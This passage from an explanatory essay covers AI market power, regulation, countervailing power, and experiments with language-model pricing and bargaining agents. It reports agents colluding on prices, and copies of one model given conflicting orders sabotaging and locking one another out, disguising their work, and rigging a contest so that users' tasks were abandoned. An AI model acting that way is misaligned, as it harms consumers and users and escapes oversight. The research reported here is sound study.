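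It is hard to say which row AI resembles, because a single training run is only part of the cost of staying ahead. A company also pays for research and failed experiments, and must soon train another model. Goldstein and Salib cite February 2026 funding rounds of $110 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic to show, correctly, that investors will back newer companies against a giant like Google. But companies would not need such sums if the main fixed cost were $1 billion.

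Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that imitation is cheap. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib accept this but point out that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the research again.

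Followers limit what a leader can charge even if they never catch up. Suppose a customer would pay 100 for the best model and 80 for a six-month-old one that is available for free. The leader can charge her no more than 20. By Goldstein and Salib's account, companies such as DeepSeek and Meta consistently release models that anyone can download and that would have led the field six months earlier. The lead has moved between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI over two or three years. During 2025, the price of OpenAI's best public model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads).

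They also argue that user data matters less than it did, because companies now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and adding more of these problems does not require more customers. Different models suit different people, so some customers will pay for two.

On this evidence, AI companies have had temporary leads rather than a secure monopoly. The weak point in Goldstein and Salib's case is that catching up is becoming a different business from leading. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year for 15 years, so leading models were becoming more demanding to build while the previous year's model was becoming cheap. If many customers need the very best model, free copies of an older one will not hold down its price much. The reply about user data also leaves open whether a company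 could use its own AI to pull ahead. Goldstein and Salib confine their conclusion to the models themselves, and agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated.

### Buying AI from a monopolist

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier. In their main model, firms in one sector adopt the AI and stop employing unskilled workers, who move into the rest of the economy and push down unskilled wages there. The supplier charges each firm an access fee to use the AI and a usage fee for each unit the firm produces, and both fees leave the country.

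The effect on the country's welfare is the product of three ratios:

(old unit cost / new unit cost)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (new income / old income).

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI, F is a domestic licence fee that each firm pays, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. The first ratio reflects cheaper production, and the second reflects lost variety, because fewer firms can afford to operate when the access fee is higher.

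Suppose α is one half, σ is 3, and AI cuts unit costs by a fifth. With no access fee and no change in income, welfare rises by 12%. If the access fee is a quarter of F and income falls by 8%, the ratios are 1.118, 0.946 and 0.92. Their product is 0.973, so the country is almost 3% worse off with AI than without it, despite the lower costs. (These inputs are invented. In the model, the fees and the displacement of workers determine income.)

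Displaced workers can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". They lose when AI arrives, even if it is cheap. A small increase in the price of AI afterwards then makes products more expensive for everyone without bringing back any jobs, because firms in the model use AI either fully or not at all.

The supplier usually raises its fees until firms are only just willing to adopt the AI. If a government caps only the usage fee, the supplier can therefore raise the access fee. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that the government has to regulate both fees, although they warn that tight limits could discourage companies from developing better AI.

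Their results are theoretical and depend heavily on the profits going abroad. If the supplier's owners lived in the country and spent their profits there, national income would hold up better, though displaced workers could still lose. Athey and Scott Morton also acknowledge that the supplier's power might be limited by open models and fast followers, two forces that Goldstein and Salib expect to last.

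### Regulating AI like a utility

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed treating AI companies like utilities in some respects. As Goldstein and Salib describe the proposals, a government could regulate the companies' prices and products, fund competitors, build a public alternative, or require the companies to share their profits with users.

Goldstein and Salib object most strongly to regulating prices and quality. A water regulator knows roughly what good water will be like in ten years, but leading researchers disagree about how to improve AI, and the only way to find out who is right is to let several companies try. They also note that utility regulation accepts a single supplier, while funding competitors is meant to prevent one. Their objection is persuasive while several companies are competing, but it would be much weaker if one company had won, since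 there would be fewer competing experiments to protect.

A government would have all three of the overseer's powers over an ordinary AI company, though some would be weaker than others. It could inspect the company's accounts and prices much as it does a utility's. Judging the product would be harder than testing a water company's output, because an AI model's behaviour varies with what people ask it to do. The government could also fine the company or limit its contracts, if the company has assets or customers that the government can reach.

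The power to replace the company depends on whether another supplier exists. For many purposes, six-month-old open models would be a good enough alternative. Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country can lose this option gradually. If firms close the operations that AI replaced, the skills and supply chains may be expensive to rebuild, weakening the country's bargaining position. They add that a dominant supplier might come under the control of a hostile country with goals other than profit.

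Regulators could not, by definition, use the second and third powers against a dominant AI, meaning a system or a group acting through it that no rival or government can check. They might still be able to observe it by measuring how much electricity and computing it uses or examining records of what it did, but only in part, because an AI stronger than its overseer might be able to mislead it. They could not use what they learned to set its prices, fine its owners or give its work to another supplier. Utility regulation is therefore a possible model for a powerful AI company that still answers to courts and has a substitute, but it offers no way to regain control once those conditions have gone.

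## Whether a few large powers keep each other in check

Where no regulator controls a dominant firm, another large organization might limit its power. In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith called this countervailing power, meaning market power on one side of a trade that limits market power on the other.

### Galbraith's thesis and Stigler's objection

Galbraith saw that American industry was becoming more concentrated. He argued that a powerful firm gives the people who deal with it a reason to organize, so opposing power tends to develop. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008) mentions two of his examples: a nationwide grocery chain that gets discounts from food producers, and large car makers that get discounts from steel producers. Trade unions play the same part against employers, and cooperatives against manufacturers.

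Buyers may fail to organize even when they have a reason to. In the running example, monopoly costs consumers 2,400 in total, but no single buyer would save more than 40 if the price fell from 60 to 20. If setting up a cooperative takes work worth 100 to whoever does it, every buyer would rather let someone else do it. A chain store doesn't have this problem, because one owner collects the savings on thousands of purchases, though the owner may keep those savings instead of passing them on to shoppers.

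George Stigler objected in 1954 that two powers may share the gains from monopoly and leave consumers no better off. In his later books, Galbraith looked more to managers inside the firm and to government, according to *Galbraith and Economic Power*. Yet in a new introduction to *American Capitalism*, he still called the chain store the best answer to the market power of big food companies.

### A monopoly supplier and a monopoly retailer

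Suppose the monopolist in the running example sells through a single retailer, which has no costs except the wholesale price, w. The retailer does best by selling (100 − w)/2 units. The supplier anticipates this, so its profit is

(w − 20) × (100 − w)/2,

which is largest when w = 60. The retailer then sells 20 units at 80 each. Two monopolies in a row are worse for everyone together than one, which would sell 40 units at 60.

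The retailer limits its sales to keep its price up, as any monopolist does, but it ignores the 40 that the supplier would earn on each extra unit.

The two firms can avoid this waste by bargaining over price and quantity together. They might agree on 40 units for a total of 1,800, or 45 each. The supplier would earn 1,000 instead of 800, and the retailer 600 instead of 400. The contract has to fix the quantity because, if the retailer could buy any amount at 45, it would take only 27.5 units and charge 72.5.

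| | One monopoly | Supplier and retailer, separate prices | Supplier and retailer, joint bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to shoppers | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Quantity | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Supplier's profit | 1,600 | 800 | 800 to 1,200 |
| Retailer's profit | none | 400 | 400 to 800 |
| Consumer surplus | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| Total surplus | 2,400 | 1,400 | 2,400 |

The bargain gives the firms 400 more in total, and consumers 600 more, than if the firms had set their prices separately. But shoppers would also have paid 60 if the supplier had sold through many competing shops. Compared with that case, a powerful retailer takes 600 from the supplier and passes none of it on to shoppers, as Stigler feared.

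Shoppers gain only if retailers are strong against the supplier and weak against their customers. The table shows the price shoppers pay at different wholesale prices. Where there are two retailers, it assumes Cournot competition.

| Wholesale price | One retailer | Two retailers | Many retailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 73.3 | 60 |
| 40 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 46.7 | 20 |

The combination is hard to achieve because a merger that helps retailers bargain with the supplier also reduces competition for shoppers. When two retailers paying a wholesale price of 60 merge, their customers benefit only if that price falls below 46.7. Snyder reports that more countervailing power can also raise consumer prices in models with competing retailers.

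### Does size earn a discount?

In some theories, a large buyer gets a lower price even from a monopolist. Suppose a monopolist can make four units, which cost 10, 20, 30 and 40, and four buyers would each pay up to 50 for one. Each buyer expects the other three to reach a deal, so it bargains over the last unit, which costs 40. Splitting the gain of 10 equally gives a price of 45. If two buyers merge, they bargain over the last two units, which together cost 70 and are worth 100 to them. Splitting the gain of 30 equally gives a total price of 85, or 42.5 per unit.

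In other theories, a buyer's size helps it only by making suppliers compete. For example, suppliers that tacitly collude have more to gain from undercutting each other for one huge order than for a small one.

Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, tested these ideas with data on nearly all prescription antibiotics sold in the United States from January 1992 to August 1996. They compared the prices that chain drugstores and independents with three or fewer shops paid the same manufacturer for the same product in the same month. A drugstore has to fill a prescription for a patented drug as the doctor wrote it, so it effectively faces a monopolist. Once the patent expires and other companies make generic copies, the drugstore has some choice. Hospitals have more choice than drugstores because they can make their doctors prescribe from a list of approved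 drugs that the hospital draws up.

| Type of antibiotic | Chains compared with independents | Hospitals compared with drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| On patent | 0.2% more | 8% less |
| Original brand, off patent | 0.3% less | 33% less |
| Generic, one maker | 1.7% less | 15% less |
| Generic, several makers | 0.3% less | 15% less |

(These are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages when they are small. The 33% is an ordinary discount of about 28%.)

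Chains got no discount from a monopolist. When several companies made the generic, Ellison and Snyder found no discount for chains that they could distinguish from zero, perhaps because those companies competed so hard that small buyers also paid low prices. Chains got a discount only between these extremes, and it was less than 2%.

The ability to refuse a drug won buyers far larger discounts than size did. Size probably doesn't explain the hospitals' discounts, since the largest hospital chain had about 170 hospitals when Ellison and Snyder wrote, while the largest drugstore chain had over 6,200 shops. The data omit secret rebates, so the hospitals' true discounts may have been even larger. Ellison and Snyder concluded that American states forming alliances to buy drugs would save little unless they were willing to leave some drugs off their lists, which patients might resent. They also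 rejected the idea that large buyers make antitrust enforcement unnecessary.

### Hospitals and insurers

Refusing to deal is also the main threat when American health insurers negotiate with hospitals. Leaving aside the cost of treatment, suppose an insurer's members value access to just one of two hospitals at 90 and access to both at 100. Each hospital adds only 10 if the insurer already has the other, so it gets 5 if it splits that gain equally with the insurer. If the two hospitals merge and bargain as one, the insurer stands to lose the whole 100, and an equal split gives the hospitals 50.

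*Mergers When Prices Are Negotiated* (Gowrisankaran, Nevo and Town, 2015) estimates a model of this bargaining for 11 hospitals and four insurers in Northern Virginia. Patients paid only 2% to 3% of the hospital bill themselves, so a 1% rise in a hospital system's price would have driven away less than 0.2% of them. Hospitals facing only these patients would have had little reason to stop raising prices. Bargaining by insurers kept margins between 22% and 58%, as expected if a hospital system lost 1.7% to 4.6% of its patients when it raised prices by 1%. Without insurance, the loss would have been 3.1% to 7.3%. Bargaining therefore restored some, but not all, of the price restraint that insurance had removed.

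Inova, a hospital system that treated 64% of the patients studied, tried to buy Prince William Hospital but dropped the plan after the FTC challenged it in 2008. Gowrisankaran and colleagues predicted that the purchase would have raised the combined system's prices by 3.1%, which would have brought in as much extra revenue as a 30.5% price increase at Prince William alone. When they modeled insurers as competing for members, the predicted increase was 7.2%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Splitting Inova into independent hospitals would have cut prices across the market by 6.8%. Competition among hospitals was therefore still needed, even with large insurers.

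Ho and Lee (2017), in *Insurer Competition in Health Care Markets*, studied the opposite change, a fall in the number of insurers. They used 2004 data on more than a million California public employees, retirees and family members. CalPERS, the agency that manages their benefits, offered plans from Blue Shield, Blue Cross and Kaiser. Ho and Lee estimated how the insurers bargained with hospitals and with CalPERS, then simulated what would happen if one insurer disappeared.

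| Insurer removed | Who sets premiums | Blue Shield's premiums | Hospital prices paid by Blue Shield | Loss per consumer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross | Insurers and CalPERS | −3.4% | −8.9% | about $10 |
| Blue Cross | Insurers alone | +11.0% | −1.1% | about $90 |
| Kaiser | Insurers and CalPERS | +16.6% | +0.6% | about $190 |

With fewer rivals, an insurer loses fewer members when it drops a hospital, so it can demand lower prices from hospitals. But it can also charge higher premiums, and hospitals then bargain for a share of the extra money. The first effect was stronger when the smaller insurer, Blue Cross, left. When Kaiser left, the two effects roughly cancelled out on average, though the prices Blue Shield paid rose or fell by as much as 10% in some areas.

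Countervailing power had an effect in these simulations, but consumers were worse off in every one. Even when premiums fell, people had fewer plans to choose from. The simulations keep the set of hospitals fixed, so they leave out some long-run effects.

### Checks outside markets

James Madison applied a similar idea to government. Defending the American constitution in 1788, he wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He expected the president, Congress and the courts each to resist attempts by the others to take over its powers. *The Classic Concept* explains that the constitution separated the branches and also gave them checks on one another. For example, the president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto.

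Dividing power can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers* (Brennan and Hamlin, 1994) describes a model of voters, a legislature and an executive in which dividing powers by function works systematically against the voters.

The supplier and retailer suggest one way this could happen. Suppose competing firms sell the good in the running example at cost, but every sale needs a permit from a corrupt official, who charges 40 for it. Buyers then get 40 units. If two officials must both approve each sale and set their bribes separately, each charges 26.7, and buyers get only 26.7 units. But if either official can grant the permit alone, each undercuts the other until the bribe disappears.

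Giving two officials a veto is more useful when the public wants less of something than when it wants more. If both have to agree before the government can imprison someone without trial, fewer people go to prison that way. A separation of powers is therefore better at preventing abuses than at getting useful things done.

Separation of powers also depends on the branches opposing each other. *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* criticizes the usual assumption that governments can control state power by dividing it among three branches and keeping them in balance. One difficulty is that legislators may not want to restrain a president from their own party.

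States have no constitution above them, but they can form alliances against whichever state threatens to dominate the rest. This balance of power protects strong states better than weak ones. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the eighteenth century, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided Poland among themselves. Sharing the territory helped keep any one of them from gaining too much on the others.

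### Three conditions for mutual checking

Large powers restrain each other only where their interests are opposed. The supplier and the retailer disagree about the wholesale price, and that conflict protects each firm from the other. It doesn't protect shoppers, because neither firm wants them to pay only 20, which would leave no profit to divide.

The powers also need comparable strength, which depends on what each could do without the other. Suppose the supplier and retailer can earn 1,600 together. Without the retailer, the supplier could earn 1,200 by selling through other shops, but the retailer has no other supplier. If they split the remaining 400 equally, the supplier gets 1,400 and the retailer 200. Even a drugstore chain with thousands of shops is in the retailer's position when it buys a patented drug.

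Finally, the powers must have no profitable deal at a third party's expense. This condition is the hardest to meet, because opponents can often gain more by cooperating than by fighting. Adams (1954) reports in *Competition, Monopoly and Countervailing Power* that the government eventually authorized both the wage increase and a price increase of $5.65 a ton in the American steel industry's 1952 wage dispute. Steel companies and their workers both got more money, and steel buyers paid at least part of it. The large coal companies in the *Pennington* case allegedly went further and used a wage agreement with the union against smaller mines.

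Two powers can stop checking each other by making a single agreement. More independent powers make such a deal harder to arrange, just as groups of four firms colluded less than pairs did in laboratory experiments. A third party affected by the powers' dealings can also have its own representative in the negotiations, as California's public employees did with CalPERS. In Ho and Lee's simulations, these employees lost far less from Blue Cross's departure when CalPERS negotiated their premiums than when the insurers set premiums alone.

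## Experiments with competing AI agents

In laboratory experiments with people, groups of four firms colluded much less than pairs did. Researchers have since run similar experiments with AI agents, which are programs that choose prices or make deals without a person approving each step. The agents often charged well above the competitive level, and adding more of them did not reliably lower prices.

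### How the tests work

Most of these experiments use the same simulated market. In each round every seller sets a price, a formula determines how many customers buy from each one, and the sellers see the results before the next round. They usually cannot communicate, and they do not know the formula. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the share of customers who buy from seller i is

exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) over all sellers).

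The 1 represents the option of buying nothing, which more customers choose as prices rise. The products differ slightly, so a seller that charges a little more than its rivals loses only some of its customers.

Researchers compare the sellers' prices with two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the price at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Perfect competition would bring the price lower, to 1. The monopoly benchmark is the price a single owner of all the products would charge. With two sellers the benchmarks are 1.47 and 1.93, so a price of 1.70 is halfway between them. With four sellers they are 1.33 and 2.05. The monopoly price rises because customers with more products to choose from are less likely to buy nothing.

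A price above the competitive benchmark does not prove that the sellers are colluding, because they may just be bad at setting prices.

### From trial and error to language models

In 2020 Calvano and three co-authors tested pairs of programs that learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. Prices settled above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price (Lee 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*). Other researchers argued that such programs may appear to collude only because they stop experimenting too soon.

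The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad and co-authors found in 2024 that where two firms competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If the software had only helped each firm find its own best price, a single adopter would probably have gained too. The pattern is consistent with collusion, though it doesn't show how the programs arrived at their prices.

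Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer replaced the trial-and-error programs with GPT-4, a language model that needs no training in the particular market and follows written instructions, called a prompt. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their main experiment, in which they ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each of two prompts. In both prompts, they told the agent to maximize long-run profit. In one, they also warned it against actions that would undermine profitability, and in the other, they added that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts but were much higher with the warning, sometimes above the monopoly price.

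The agents wrote plans for themselves each round, and these often mentioned avoiding a price war. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision, so Fish and her co-authors tested whether this concern affected prices. They returned finished simulations to an earlier round, inserted text expressing concern about a price war, and reran them. Prices rose, which suggests that such concerns influence what the agents charge.

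Garra repeated the main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. A small change in wording therefore determined whether a typical market looked collusive.

### From two sellers to five

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number of sellers. Their agents used a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. The researchers told "patient" agents to value profit in the next round at 95% of profit in the current one, and "myopic" agents to ignore the future. They ran each kind of market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped early if all the prices stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 consecutive rounds.

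Two myopic agents charged the competitive price. Patient agents charged 22% more with two sellers, 36% more with three, 11% more with four and 3% more with five. All these percentages use the competitive price for two sellers as the baseline, although competition should lower prices in larger markets. The table compares each market with its own benchmarks, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Distance to monopoly |
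|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

By this measure, five agents charged about 15% more than the competitive price for five sellers. This is an underestimate, because the five-seller markets never settled and Keppo and colleagues therefore reported the lowest of the five prices in the final round.

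Adding sellers weakened collusion, but only when there were more than three. Markets took an average of 195 rounds to settle with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four.

The larger groups probably did worse because they had trouble settling on the same price, as groups of people did in the laboratory. Impatience does not explain the result. In this market, two sellers can sustain the monopoly price by threatening a permanent return to the competitive price if they value the next round at least 40% as much as the current one. Five sellers can do so if they value it about 60% as much, and the agents were told to value it 95% as much.

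Keppo and colleagues also paired agents that differed from each other:

- A patient agent and a myopic one charged 10% more than the competitive price, compared with 22% for two patient agents.
- When only one agent could see its rival's past prices, they charged 7% more. In a typical run, the agent without this information stayed at 1.60 and the other undercut it at 1.55.
- A language model and a trial-and-error program never settled. In the final round, the lower of their two prices was 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above it if the program was still learning.
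- A larger and a smaller version of the same language model charged 21% more, almost as much as two large ones. The smaller one came to follow the larger one's price.

These results suggest that differences between sellers usually make collusion harder, but a check with another model, GPT-5-mini, gave a less clear result. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.93. Pairing a patient agent with a less patient one lowered the average price to 2.00, and giving the agents unequal data lowered it to 2.09. Keppo and colleagues read this as the same weakening of collusion, but both prices are still above the monopoly level. At 2.31, sellers lose so many customers that they gain only about 14% of the extra profit that a monopoly offers. If both charged 2.00, they would gain about 96% of it. Making the agents less alike helped consumers slightly, but it also brought the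 sellers' profits closer to those of a well-run cartel.

### Four sellers and four models

Lee kept the number of sellers at four and varied the model. He used the cheapest model from each of four providers, set to its lowest reasoning level. He ran each kind of market 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50 rounds. He reports profits as a share of the monopoly rent, which is the extra profit sellers would earn by charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one. The last column gives consumer surplus on a scale where monopoly is 0% and the competitive benchmark is 100%.

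| Model used by all four sellers | Average price | Share of monopoly rent | Runs that settled | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 | 21% |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 | −19% |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 | 76% |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 | −11% |

The GPT sellers earned less than they would have at the competitive benchmark because they priced too high for most customers, not because they competed. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. If all four sellers charge 3.00, only about 7% of customers buy, compared with 76% at the monopoly price and 98% at the competitive price. Lee found no profit calculations in the GPT agents' plans, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had last changed its own.

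Consumers paid more in these markets than a monopolist would have charged, but the sellers did not collect the difference. Total surplus was about 40% of its competitive level, compared with the 87% it would have been under a monopoly. Economic models of monopoly assume that a firm stops raising its price when a further increase would not raise its profit, but these agents kept raising their prices past that point.

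The other three models also behaved differently from the patient firms of economic theory. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them, so markets that started higher tended to end higher. Four of the Gemini markets, however, stayed at 3.00. When a rival newly undercut a Gemini or Claude agent after round 30, the agent lowered its own price in the next round only about one time in five.

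Tacit collusion is supposed to last because each firm expects its rivals to respond to a price cut. If rivals rarely respond, prices stay high only because no firm takes full advantage. Lee calculates that when three rivals charge the monopoly price, a seller that undercuts them by charging 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. A better optimizer might therefore end the high prices in these markets, at least until the others learned to respond.

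Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. On average, sellers captured 31% of the monopoly rent in mixed markets and 40% in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92%, more than either model did in a single-model market. Replacing two of the four DeepSeek agents with Gemini raised the share from 24% to 73%. With one agent of each model, however, sellers captured only 2%, and half of the runs ended near the competitive price. This was the only mixed market significantly less collusive than the single-model markets for the same models.

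The agents that kept prices up benefited less than the agents that undercut them. In the markets that combined Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. The six-cent gap gave each DeepSeek agent an advantage worth more than a quarter of the monopoly rent. The members of Selten's cartel had the same problem with firms outside the cartel.

### What an agent can see

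Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that even a single model can produce very different markets. They mostly used Gemini 3 Flash, in a market where every seller offers the same product and all customers buy from the cheapest. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and customers will pay up to 0.36. Under Bertrand's reasoning, two firms should end up charging about 0.10.

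In one arrangement, the agent set a price every round after seeing a full record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices. Two such agents left consumers 15% of the available surplus, which implies an average price of about 0.32. In other arrangements, the agent saw only a summary of its own results. It then assigned a probability to each possible price, and a program used those probabilities to draw prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Two such agents left consumers 95% of the surplus.

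To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the market with differing products and changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the gap between prices and the competitive level. These reductions fit Keppo and colleagues' result for unequal data and the theory that secret discounts undermine collusion.

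Hiding prices does not always bring them down to cost. When one agent could see everything and the other could not see its rival's price, the second learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. The market price averaged 0.26 at the end, compared with 0.36 when both agents could see each other's prices. Each figure comes from a single run.

Bichler and colleagues also tested whether a firm would want such an agent. Against four conventional learning programs, the agent that saw only summaries earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting them while they were still learning. Firms may therefore adopt language models because they compete well, and the risk of high prices may come later, when rivals have adopted them too.

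The advantage has limits. One conventional program that made full use of its rival's prices priced just below the language model's high price and earned 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the language model lowered its price.

### Numbers or kinds of agent

Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that adding a fourth seller makes a large difference. Lee's results show that four sellers can earn close to monopoly profits or charge far more than the monopoly price, depending on the model. Average prices in Lee's single-model markets with four sellers ranged from 24% of the way to the monopoly price for DeepSeek to 178% for GPT. That range is wider than the one Keppo and colleagues found when they changed the number of sellers from two to five. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and gave the agents different amounts of history. Neither study varied the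 model and the number of sellers together.

Other results also suggest that having more agents offers little protection on its own. In Bichler and colleagues' single runs, four agents with full records ended at the highest possible price, while three ended at an average of 0.26. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran pricing games with three to eight agents, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic does not say how often it ran these games or give benchmark prices, so the results show that larger groups can collude but not how much it costs consumers.

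Anthropic attributes this partly to how similarly its agents behave. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their copy of a project. Agents that set prices the same way can arrive at the same price without negotiating, so eight copies of one model may collude more easily than eight different firms. But acting alike can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated game where each agent could cooperate or betray the others, all the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

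All these experimental markets leave out much of what limits real cartels. Customers follow a fixed formula, so they cannot negotiate or organize, and new firms usually cannot enter. When Garra added an active new seller to a market of two, prices fell below the competitive benchmark, a stronger effect than any other remedy in the study had. But real firms can also talk to each other, which the experiments rarely let agents do.

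Instructions not to collude had inconsistent effects. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, two patient agents charged 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive price of 1.47. Garra found that a warning reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Making agents expect to pay damages brought prices close to the competitive level. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. A firm that profits from high prices would also have little reason to include such an instruction, even if it worked.

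### Agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic also studied agents given instructions that they could not all carry out. It asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran this experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

With every model, the agents soon treated each other as deliberate opponents. They stopped one another's programs, blocked access to the shared system and disguised their own work. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent shutting out the rest or never ended. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

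Greater ability let the agents take control faster as well as make peace. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others first and negotiated afterwards.

This experiment shows that equally strong agents with opposed aims need not reach a useful balance, because they could block one another indefinitely while the work went undone. It was not a market, since the agents had nothing to trade and nobody had decided who owned the program. Some of the settlements were also bad for users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour it, and the losers then accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. In many other successful runs, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide.

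### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In the pricing games, sellers set a price and customers either buy at that price or don't. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that bargained over individual items on behalf of real people. In December 2025, 69 employees described what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents traded for a week without further instructions. In the version whose deals the employees honored by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

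Anthropic ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

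A used bicycle has no close substitute in a market of 69 people. Its buyer and seller are in the same position as Crusoe and Friday, who could both gain from many different deals, and the better bargainer gets more of that gain. The dozens of other traders did little to prevent this. If many identical bicycles had been for sale, a buyer with a weak agent could have bought one from someone else at the going rate, so the stronger agent's advantage would probably have been smaller.

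The price estimates rely on completed deals, so they may overstate how well Opus agents bargained if those agents also picked better opportunities. The participants were colleagues trading small items, and some had asked their agents to be friendly. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, whereas wording had strong effects in the pricing games.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of 28 people who had each model as their agent once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Competition between companies that supply agents depends on customers leaving the worse ones, and these people would have had little reason to switch.

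## When competing AI advisers can replace one aligned adviser

The weaker agents in Project Deal got worse prices, but they had the same goal as the people they represented. An AI adviser built by a company with something to sell may not share its user's goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether several advisers, each misaligned with the user in its own way, can serve her as well as one adviser that shares her goals.

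### The setting

A user has to choose an action, and her AI advisers have information relevant to the choice. The company behind each adviser first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how the adviser will respond to anything the user might say. A company can make this commitment by releasing a model with fixed weights. The user learns the rules, questions the advisers and then acts. The companies care about what she does, and in equilibrium none of them would gain by changing only its own rule.

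The central condition is that the user's goals are close to a weighted average of the advisers' goals. Let u(a, y) be the value to her of action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to adviser i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every set of facts

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

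The constant is harmless because adding the same amount to every outcome does not change which one is best. No single adviser has to be closely aligned with the user, and nobody has to know the weights.

### Two drug companies

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers are sponsored by drug companies. Suppose 60% of her patients need drug A and 40% need drug B, and she can't tell which patients need which drug. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one nothing. Each adviser values the patient's benefit, plus a bonus of 15 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

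Without advice, she prescribes A to everyone, and patients get 6 on average. If A's adviser is the only one, it does best by telling her nothing. If B's adviser is the only one, it does best by recommending B for everyone who needs it and for two thirds of those who need A. Half of the patients for whom it recommends B then need B, so she has no reason to ignore the recommendation. Patients again get 6 on average, so neither adviser alone helps them.

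Now suppose she has both advisers, tests them, and uses whichever serves her patients better.

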